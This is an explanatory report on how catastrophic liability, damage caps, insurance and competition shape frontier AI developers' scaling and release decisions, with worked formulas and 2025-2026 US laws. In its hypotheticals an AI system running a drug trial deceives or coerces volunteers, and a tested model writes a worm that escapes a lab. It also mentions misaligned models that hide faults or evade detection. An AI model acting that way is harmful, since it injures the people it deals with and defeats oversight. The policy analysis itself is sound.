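# Does the risk of catastrophic liability affect how fast frontier AI developers scale and release models?

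## What would a developer owe after an AI catastrophe, and what would a cap change?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. If one of their models contributed to a disaster, the people hurt could sue the developer under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that require someone who wrongfully injures another to pay for the damage. Damages could reach many billions of dollars, but the disaster may never happen. It is an open question whether remote catastrophic liability (a duty to pay very large sums for an event that is very unlikely in any one year) affects what a company does today, and legislators considering limits on such damages need an answer.

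### A blackout in court

Suppose a developer releases a model, and eight months later a criminal group uses it to find flaws in a regional power grid's control software. The group shuts the grid down for nine days in January. People die in unheated homes, transformers burn out, food spoils in warehouses, and thousands of firms lose business. The criminals are abroad and have no money that anyone can seize, but the developer has plenty of money.

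The victims' families and the utility would most likely sue the developer for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. They would not need a new statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a general duty of care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. One of their hypothetical cases resembles the blackout: a company releases a system without testing it carefully for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and an attacker uses it to build a destructive computer worm that he could not have built otherwise. They think it plausible that the company would be liable. A shop that only lost nine days of sales would have a weaker claim, because courts are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

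A developer can follow standard industry practice and still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one, and the court found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, if three more weeks of testing would have exposed a model's ability to attack power grids, a jury could find the developer negligent for not delaying release to do that testing, even if every rival had skipped it too.

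Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They might conceivably add training and releasing frontier models, but van der Merwe and his co-authors stress that judges are slow to extend the rule and seldom apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control. Victims could also sue under product liability law, which is partly strict, but this depends on whether courts regard an AI model as a "product". In 2024, courts most often decided that software was not a product.

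Compensatory damages cover what the victims lost. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the developer and deter others, but a claimant normally has to show something worse than carelessness. A claimant could show this with an internal email in which a manager acknowledges the danger to power grids and orders the launch anyway.

Proving the negligence claim would be hard, starting with causation. The claimants would have to find out whether the attackers used a model, which one, and what it contributed. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The grid case would attract more investigators, but the developer's lawyers could still argue that the group would have succeeded with a rival's model, or that the utility had left a flaw unrepaired for years.

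The criminals' involvement also makes it harder to hold the developer liable, because courts tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Frontier developers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee misuse, since many of them publicly acknowledge that their models could be misused. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers from liability for entirely foreseeable shootings because they thought such suits were socially undesirable. A developer could therefore be liable for a blackout in one state but not for the same blackout in another.

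Even if the claimants win all of this, judges sometimes reduce liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate, and no court can collect more than the company and its insurers have. A company with too few assets to pay what a court could award is judgment-proof, and losses beyond its assets give it no financial reason to take care. A final judgment may also take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before then. Van der Merwe and his co-authors conclude that tort law alone would deter far too little, though they add that the threat of long litigation can itself influence a company. Their conclusion is a reasoned forecast, since there was little or no case law on general-purpose frontier models when they wrote.

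### The law in December 2026

No US statute caps damages specifically for frontier AI developers. Some states limit punitive damages or damages for pain and suffering, whoever the defendant is, and an AI company could invoke those limits.

Three states have passed laws about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. All three laws require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires a yearly independent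 audit, starting on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of this gives the blackout's victims a new claim. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts. California's act has no express bar, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and it separately lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. The victims keep any existing claims, because the California act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all contain a clause preserving rights and remedies under other law. New York's act also leaves a developer free to argue that some other person or factor, such as the utility's old software, was responsible for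 the harm.

The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois set $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All three laws define a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Compensation for $1 billion in property damage would be a thousand times the largest fine for a first violation, and compensation for a $50 billion blackout would be 50,000 times that fine. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer might commit several violations at once, but it would take a great many for the fines to approach the damages.

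The fines also punish breaches of the statutes' rules, such as filing a report late, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that files every report and follows its own framework owes no fine even if its model enables a blackout. The blackout might not even count as a catastrophe under these statutes, because their clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and the criminals in the example were directing theirs. The statutes could still matter in the tort case. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and evidence that the developer ignored its published framework would hurt its defense. Compliance, however, does not normally excuse a defendant unless the legislature has said that it does.

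Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals on AI developers' liability, some of which would limit it and others expand it. The White House's framework of March 2026 would shield developers from lawsuits and asks Congress to override state laws on developer liability (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable law in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That seems clearly to include ordinary negligence law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has also drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*,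 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A Senate draft would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

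### Caps and shields

A liability cap is a legal maximum on the damages a company can owe for one event. A liability shield removes liability altogether if the company meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. Under SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a company could meet the conditions by accepting European or federal safety terms. The blackout's victims would share at most $10 billion under a $10 billion cap, and would get nothing from the developer if it had met a shield's conditions.

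What a cap does to a company's incentives depends on what the company could have paid anyway. Expected liability is the probability of the harm, times the chance of being made to pay, times the sum that claimants can collect:

expected liability = p × q × min(D, A, C)

Here p is the probability of the disaster in a given year, and q is the chance that the developer ends up paying for it. D is the damages a court would award, A is the company's assets and insurance, and C is the cap. The collectible sum is the smallest of D, A and C. In an invented example, p is 1 in 1,000, q is 1 in 4, D is $100 billion and A is $60 billion. With no cap, expected liability is $15 million a year. A cap of $80 billion doesn't change that, because the company would run out of money first. A cap of $10 billion lowers it to $2.5 million.

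The best-known working model is the cap on damages from nuclear accidents, which dates back to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version for AI. The developer would be strictly liable, so the blackout's victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusively liable, so they would have only one defendant. In exchange, its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance for it. Trout answers the worry that a cap invites recklessness by pointing out that insolvency already limits what anyone pays. Trout adds that a cap set well above a company's own means, backed by compulsory insurance, would increase the amount victims could collect. Kierans and colleagues reply that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

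A nuclear-style cap limits a developer's liability but also requires it to carry insurance, whereas a bare cap only limits liability. Premiums replace an uncertain bill in the distant future with a certain one this year, so liability might affect a developer's decisions more under Trout's scheme than it does now. Trout also suggests that a cap far above roughly $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity, which for a frontier developer means fewer or smaller models, or later launches. The short workshop paper gives no data for this claim, but if it is right, raising liability beyond some point can slow a company down without making it any safer.

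### Training a model and releasing it

Developers set their speed through scaling and release decisions. In a scaling decision, they choose how much computing power to commit to training, often years ahead. In a release decision, they choose when to make a trained model available, to whom and with what safeguards.

A decision to scale creates liability only through what later happens with the model, but some of that can happen before release. In another of van der Merwe's cases, researchers test an unreleased model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the laboratory and damages millions of machines. No criminal's act comes between the developer and the harm, and the developer never gave up control of the dangerous thing, so both negligence and strict liability look easier to establish than in the blackout case. Ordinary internal use carries a similar exposure, so a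 developer that delays a launch but uses the model internally postpones only part of its liability. Kierans and colleagues cite concerns that companies may run their most advanced systems in-house for long periods to speed up their own research, where regulators cannot see them.

Theft is the remaining danger before release. Someone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards. If our criminals had stolen the model, the claimants would have to show that the developer's security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where operators stay liable for harm by third parties if they failed to secure their plants, though this is only an analogy for AI. California's legislators evidently had these routes to harm in mind, because their definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and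 use as well as deployment. Large developers must also regularly give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Public release creates the most exposure to liability because it opens the model to all users, including malicious ones. By then the developer also has test results and knows the most about the model, so a jury could later consider whether it should have spent a few more weeks on safeguards. At the scaling stage, any harm is still several decisions away, and executives can tell themselves that safeguards will be ready in time. Liability is therefore likely to affect release decisions more than scaling decisions, if it affects either.

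The effect of a cap depends on whether remote liability influences developers now. It may not, because executives treat the probability as zero, expect to have left before any judgment, or believe that a rival will launch regardless. In that case, a cap would not change the pace of development, and the main losers would be the victims of a disaster, who would collect less. If remote liability does influence developers, a cap low enough to bind would reduce the expected cost of training a larger model and launching it sooner, giving them less reason to wait.

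## When would expected liability outweigh the cost of waiting?

Consider a developer that has finished training a model and can either launch it now or spend several more weeks testing it and strengthening its safeguards. If the developer cares only about money, it should wait when the expected liability it avoids is larger than the cost of delay, meaning the profit, market position and funding it expects to lose by waiting:

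Δp × q × min(H, C, A) > K

Here Δp is how much waiting reduces the probability of a disaster over the model's whole time in use. As before, q is the chance that the developer ends up paying, C is the cap, and A is the developer's assets and insurance. H is compensable harm, meaning damage after which courts, victims and a solvent defendant would still exist. K is the cost of delay. The formula uses Δp because waiting seldom removes a danger completely. If three weeks of testing cuts the risk from 1% to 0.7%, Δp is only 0.3 percentage points.

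Courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, B < PL, a defendant breaches its duty if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L) (*Operational Agency*, 2026). The formula includes the whole loss, but a developer that cares only about money counts just the part it expects to pay. A jury could therefore find a developer negligent for not waiting, even if waiting would have cost the developer more than it saved in expected liability.

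Real developers may care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Whether expected liability outweighs the cost of waiting is therefore only part of such a company's decision.

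### A worked example

Suppose K is $850 million, which is 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reported that revenue as $17 billion in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A company of that size would lose $850 million if a launch were delayed by six or seven weeks and it lost a tenth of its sales during the delay. Suppose also that q is 0.5, that compensable harm is $500 billion, and that the developer's assets exceed $500 billion. All of these values except the revenue figure are assumptions, and q in particular is a guess.

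Without a cap, a disaster would cost the developer $250 billion on average (half of $500 billion). Waiting pays if Δp exceeds $850 million divided by $250 billion, which is 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. Commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025). With a cap at that amount, the average cost of a disaster drops to $10 billion, and waiting pays only if Δp exceeds 8.5%, or about 1 in 12.

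Without the cap, the developer waits if Δp is above 0.34%; with it, the developer waits only if Δp is above 8.5%. Few executives can believe that a few weeks' work on one model would remove an 8.5% chance of a $500 billion disaster, so this cap would remove the financial reason to wait in nearly every case where one existed. A jury applying Hand's formula to the same numbers would expect the developer to wait whenever Δp exceeded 0.17%. Under the cap, a developer with a Δp between 0.17% and 8.5% would therefore be negligent to launch, but would still expect to be better off financially than if it waited.

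Other values of K and q move both thresholds:

| Cost of delay (K) | Chance of paying (q) | Waiting pays above, no cap | Waiting pays above, $20 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $127.5 million | 0.5 | 0.051% | 1.3% |
| $127.5 million | 0.1 | 0.26% | 6.4% |
| $850 million | 0.5 | 0.34% | 8.5% |
| $850 million | 0.1 | 1.7% | 42.5% |
| $8.5 billion | 0.5 | 3.4% | 85% |
| $8.5 billion | 0.1 | 17% | never |

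The cap cuts liability from $500 billion to $20 billion, which multiplies every threshold by 25. The last row describes a developer that would lose half a quarter's revenue by waiting, perhaps because customers moved to a rival and stayed there. With a cap and a weak legal case against it, that developer would not wait even if a disaster were otherwise certain and waiting would prevent it.

The first two rows use profit instead of revenue because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models, so lost revenue overstates the cost of a delay. Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin as 15%, and 15% of $850 million is $127.5 million. That figure may be too low. A developer that has already committed to pay for computing power saves little of that money when sales fall, so its loss is closer to the full revenue. Average profit can also be misleading. Before adjustments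 for stock-based pay and charitable donations, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which would wrongly imply that it gains money by losing sales. The right measure is lost revenue minus the costs actually saved, but outsiders can't see that figure.

How the developer measures the cost of delay matters most for the least likely disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and waiting would remove it entirely, so that Δp is 0.1%. If the developer measures the cost of delay by lost revenue, it launches with or without a liability cap. If it measures by lost profit, it launches with a cap but waits without one.

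So far q has stayed fixed, which suits strict liability. Under negligence, waiting can also lower q, because claimants will find it harder to show that a developer was careless if it ran the extra tests. Suppose the delay cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.8% but also cuts q from 0.5 to 0.25. Without a cap, expected liability falls from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, which justifies the delay even though Δp is only 0.2%. With the $20 billion cap, the delay reduces expected liability by $60 million, which is too little to justify waiting, so the developer launches.

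A developer can also lower q without making anything safer. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating their models' risks or writing them down, because the records might later help plaintiffs.

Developers may also have cheaper options than waiting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In his example, tests on a new model reveal dangerous capabilities and signs that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company can train away the one fault it noticed, which costs little but almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. It can also roll the model back to an earlier stage and retrain it, or wait until researchers have better tools.

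Suppose the quick patch costs $20 million and cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points, while waiting costs $850 million and cuts it by a full point. Without a liability cap, the extra 0.7-point reduction lowers the developer's expected liability by $1.75 billion. That is more than the extra $830 million cost of waiting, so the developer waits. With a $20 billion cap, the same reduction lowers expected liability by only $70 million, so the developer applies the patch and launches.

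### What a court could collect

The example assumed the developer had more than $500 billion that a court could reach. Trout uses developers' finances in mid-2025 to assess whether they could pay a smaller sum, $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Such a bill would very plausibly have bankrupted Mistral or Cohere, which had annual revenues of roughly $30 million and $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, but their investors might equally have rushed to get out. Trout thought xAI was safer, partly because Elon Musk backed it.

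Anthropic has become much richer since then. Williams found in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June 2026. By the end of September, before its public share offering, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That is seven times Trout's test sum and less than a third of $500 billion. If A is $146.6 billion, the threshold without a cap rises from 0.34% to 1.2%.

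Victims might not get all of this money. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In a bankruptcy, suppliers would compete with victims for the same money, and lenders might withdraw the credit line. Subtracting the $70 billion from it raises the threshold to 2.2%.

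A company's owners can lose more than its victims can collect, though. The usual model of judgment-proof companies counts only current assets, and Trout objects that it ignores future profits. Stockholders in a bankrupt developer would lose a business they expected to earn money for decades. An uncapped judgment could therefore frighten them more than one would expect from Anthropic's bank balance, but a $20 billion judgment would leave the business intact.

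Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main thing distorting developers' decisions. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because other pressures, including the race for market share, matter more. This is a hunch about two executives, but if it is right, it weakens both the case that a cap would matter and the case for compulsory insurance.

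Insurance can add to what victims collect, within limits. Trout's $20 billion ceiling is based on existing practice. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. Weil puts the limit nearer $10 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the classical criteria for an insurable risk, but an AI catastrophe has no obvious maximum. Trout also considers it all but certain that current policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so the victims of the blackout in the earlier example would probably get nothing from the developer's existing insurers.

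*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers could offer explicit AI coverage with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. For the worst risks, it suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose buyers lose money if the disaster happens) and government backing.

More insurance does not always make a developer more cautious. If an insurer pays the $20 billion, the developer loses only its premiums and whatever the policy does not cover. It then has a reason to wait only if the insurer charges less to cover a model that has had more testing.

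Some harms would be too large for a developer to pay for. Weil's example is a system that kills a million people. At $10 million each, roughly the value that US regulators place on a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, or nearly 70 times Anthropic's $146.6 billion. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, but the conclusion would hold. As Weil notes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, such an award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Any further harm would then cost the developer nothing. The courts might stop working in a still larger disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

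In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. If so, even a developer with perfect foresight and no cap on its liability would leave out most of the expected harm when weighing liability against the cost of waiting.

### Charging for near misses

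Weil proposes making companies pay for that danger earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that they can afford to compensate. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and they fall ill. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all, and that the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

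Such awards could change whether a developer waits. Compensatory damages of $10 million would not justify a delay that costs $850 million. But if more testing would have halved the risk of catastrophe, it would also have cut the punitive award by $1 billion, so a developer that expected the near miss and the lawsuit would have done better to wait. A state limit on punitive damages would change this result, but a $20 billion cap would not, because the whole award is only about $2 billion.

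The $2 billion award charges the developer for the full risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of one was 1 in 4, the developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If that conduct has a 1 in 4 chance of causing $10 million of harm, CT is $2.5 million, and the total punitive award rises to $8 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could base CT on the harm the system actually did. The award would then fall back to $2 billion, and the developer would again pay too little on average.

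One objection is that developers would learn to suppress small incidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a company might train its model never to mislead trial volunteers without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. Weil accepts that this is a danger and calls it a "Goodhart problem", after the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

The last fraction in the formula, EP/EA, is meant to help by awarding more to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely tied to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls, relative to the plaintiff's kind of injury, when the developer guards against that injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. A developer that removes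 some small harms but leaves N unchanged would still expect to pay the same total in punitive damages, divided among fewer plaintiffs.

The protection fails if the developer eliminates every compensable incident, because nobody could then sue. Weil acknowledges this gap. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, raised a related worry about systems capable enough to do serious harm and get away with it. Weil replied that failed attempts would still be likely and that a developer need only expect some near misses, but admitted not knowing how common they would be.

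The law would also have to change. Claimants could rarely prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, and courts are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensatory damages. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times as large as compensatory damages. Weil thinks judges could make the change but probably won't, and looks to legislatures instead.

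Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the scheme would work well even then. Incidents that reveal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, juries' estimates would vary widely, and a developer might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the likelihood of various disasters. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each developer's fee could also be calculated without its own answers.

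Because the fee applies to training, it could affect scaling decisions as well as releases. Weil objects to taxing AI risk on the grounds that nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before deployment, whereas a jury can learn something from how a system failed. But the jury would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, so this advantage may be small.

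### How much can tort law do?

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to fill the gap until legislators pass meaningful regulation, and to reinforce that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil, by contrast, wants liability at the center, with other policies filling the gaps. Weil still held this position when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk making the case for liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance.

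They disagree partly about who can work out what makes a model safe. Weil argues that regulators are good at enforcing known precautions, but that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and that developers are better placed than government agencies to find out. A company that expects to pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires. Sometimes the best precaution is to delay a release. If a developer thinks a launch carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil wants it to "wait six months" for better tools to inspect the model.

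Negligence law would rarely require developers to wait. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A jury might fault a developer for skipping a known three-week test, but probably not for launching before the science had matured. Weil therefore favors strict liability, which would apply in both cases. In the worked example without a cap, if strict liability raised q from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold for waiting would fall from 1.7% to 0.34%.

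Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that strict liability would discourage valuable work, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but capture only part of the benefit. Weil answers that governments can subsidize the benefits directly, and that excusing companies from paying for harm is a clumsy way to do it. This seems right in principle, but it depends on legislators choosing the subsidies well, and Weil has little faith in their ability to write safety rules.

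The liability a developer expects also depends on its own estimate of the risk. The companies most eager to launch may be those that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Van der Merwe and his co-authors compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. They would have regulators require certain precautions of every developer. Weil would require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to launch if it could neither find an insurer to cover its model at an affordable price nor raise enough capital to cover itself.

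Compulsory insurance would give insurers, who judge risk more cautiously than developers, a say in the decision. But if insurers can cover only $20 billion, they have no more reason than the developer to distinguish a $50 billion disaster from a $5 trillion one. Weil's proposal would still need punitive damages, or a government willing to require so much coverage that some models could not launch.

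Both sides agree that existing law is inadequate for the largest harms and that legislators should improve the rules. Weil also concedes that liability cannot reach some indirect harms, such as those that follow when a company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and a third company then rushes out something dangerous. Neither side offers evidence that a frontier developer has weighed a possible court judgment when choosing a launch date.

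## Does competition cancel the effect of liability?

The comparison between expected liability and the cost of delay assumes that waiting makes a disaster less likely. That may be false if the developer has a close rival. If one company spends three more weeks on testing and another releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, a disaster is about as likely as before, and the cautious company has also lost customers.

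Tan (2026) models this worry formally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and finds that the risk of a disaster that would hurt all competitors equally would not deter any of them, however large the disaster. This result doesn't apply to legal liability if only the company that releases the AI model has to pay.

### Why a shared disaster drops out

Tan's players are two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, but the same equations can describe two companies. The first to release is the leader. It pays a cost I and wins a prize worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. The released system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D, which here means the player's own loss and not the damages a court would award. The expected payoffs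 are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000 and V is 50, all in billions of dollars. Suppose also that π is 0.9 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The leader expects to gain 45 from the prize, lose 100 to a possible disaster and spend 10, for a total of −65. The follower expects −100, so releasing at an expected loss is still better than letting the rival release.

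A player is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal. Because (1 − π)D appears in both, it cancels, and the prize at which a player releases is:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

With these numbers, each player releases once the prize is worth $11.1 billion, and that threshold would stay the same if the disaster were ten times worse. A player without a rival would compare releasing with doing nothing, and would wait until the prize reached $122.2 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players in it release even though they expect to lose by doing so.

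A larger D widens this region by raising its upper end. Proposition 3 in the paper appears to have a sign reversed, though the conclusion is still right. The proposition has the lower threshold minus the upper one increasing with D, but that difference decreases.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result by modeling firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms in the market exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well try to win.

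### Only the company that releases pays

Now suppose that the leader must also pay damages of P if its system proves unsafe. This adds a loss of (1 − π)P to the leader's payoff and nothing to the follower's, so it does not cancel. The release threshold becomes:

V = [I + (1 − π)P] / [(1 − 2S)π]

With liability of $500 billion, the leader waits until the prize is worth $66.7 billion. A cap of $20 billion lowers the threshold to $13.3 billion. If the prize were worth $50 billion, the leader would therefore release only with the cap. If the prize doubled every year, an invented rate, the cap would bring the release forward by about two years and four months.

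A 10% chance of disaster is hardly remote, however. The effect of the cap shrinks quickly as the disaster becomes less likely:

| Chance of disaster | No liability | $20 billion | $500 billion | Planner who counts both players' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 233.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 10.3 | 15.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

*Prize at which release occurs, in billions of dollars.*

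At a 1% chance of disaster, the same cap brings the release forward by about seven months, and at 0.1% by less than four weeks. These calculations hold safety fixed, but in Tan's model safety improves with time spent on research. Including that improvement would shorten the delays, because the thresholds would fall while the company waited.

The cap also makes no difference once the prize exceeds the higher threshold, because the developer would release without waiting either way. If a single release were worth $300 billion, which Trout gives as OpenAI's valuation in 2025, a developer facing a 10% chance of disaster would go ahead with or without the cap. Only liability above $2.6 trillion would make it wait. This example overstates the problem, since a company's valuation covers much more than one release.

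Tan claims that liability must reach 2D, or $2 trillion in the example, to eliminate the suicide region. By Tan's own definition of that region, half that amount is enough, because at $1 trillion the release threshold is $122.2 billion, the same as for a player without a rival. Liability of 2D matches the stricter standard of a planner who counts both players' losses and waits until the prize is worth $233.3 billion.

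Although Tan calls this the "double liability rule", it charges the leader only once for all the harm in the model. Normally a company would take its own loss into account, so it would need to pay only for its rival's. In this race it ignores its own loss because it expects to suffer that loss anyway. For companies, even 2D would be too little, since most victims of a disaster would be members of the public, whose losses the model leaves out. Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, tort law, and competition*, similarly argue that races push firms in general to launch products too early, so punitive damages may be justified to slow them down.

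The formula also assumes that the leader always pays what it owes. If the chance of paying is 0.5, as in the earlier example of a single company, liability of $500 billion has the same effect as $250 billion that is certain to be paid, and the threshold drops from $66.7 billion to $38.9 billion. If the disaster destroyed the courts or the company, nobody could collect, and the threshold would go back to $11.1 billion.

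As a remedy, Tan proposes that developers put the money in escrow or a catastrophe bond beforehand and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's text, the developer loses the deposit whether or not the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the equation, the developer loses it only if the system is unsafe. If developers always lost the deposit for an uncertified release, a $20 billion deposit would raise the threshold to $33.3 billion rather than $13.3 billion, and a $200 billion deposit would raise it to the planner's threshold.

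Liability can also cancel out if companies share it regardless of which one caused the disaster. The leader's decision depends on how much more it would pay than the follower. If courts could not tell whose model was responsible and split a $500 billion bill equally between the two companies, each would owe $250 billion whichever released first, and the bill would drop out of the leader's decision just as D does. A mutual insurer that spread one developer's losses evenly over all its members would have the same effect, unless it charged the more dangerous members higher premiums.

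### Would the rival release anyway?

Tan compares releasing a system with watching a rival release one, but leaves out the possibility that neither company releases. If the rival would hold back for as long as the first company did, releasing would create a new danger, and the shared disaster would again count in the first company's decision. The threshold for release would be $122.2 billion with no liability, $124.4 billion with $20 billion of liability and $177.8 billion with $500 billion. At the same invented growth rate, the cap would then bring release forward by about six months, compared with more than two years if the rival was certain to go ahead.

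Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how restraint can be stable. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Neither gains by breaking a mutual restraint if:

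c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

For example, let A be 1,000, B be 200 and x be 0.25. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by 200, so it isn't worthwhile if the shared cost is above 200. But if the rival is already accelerating, the country bears that cost anyway and does better to accelerate too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

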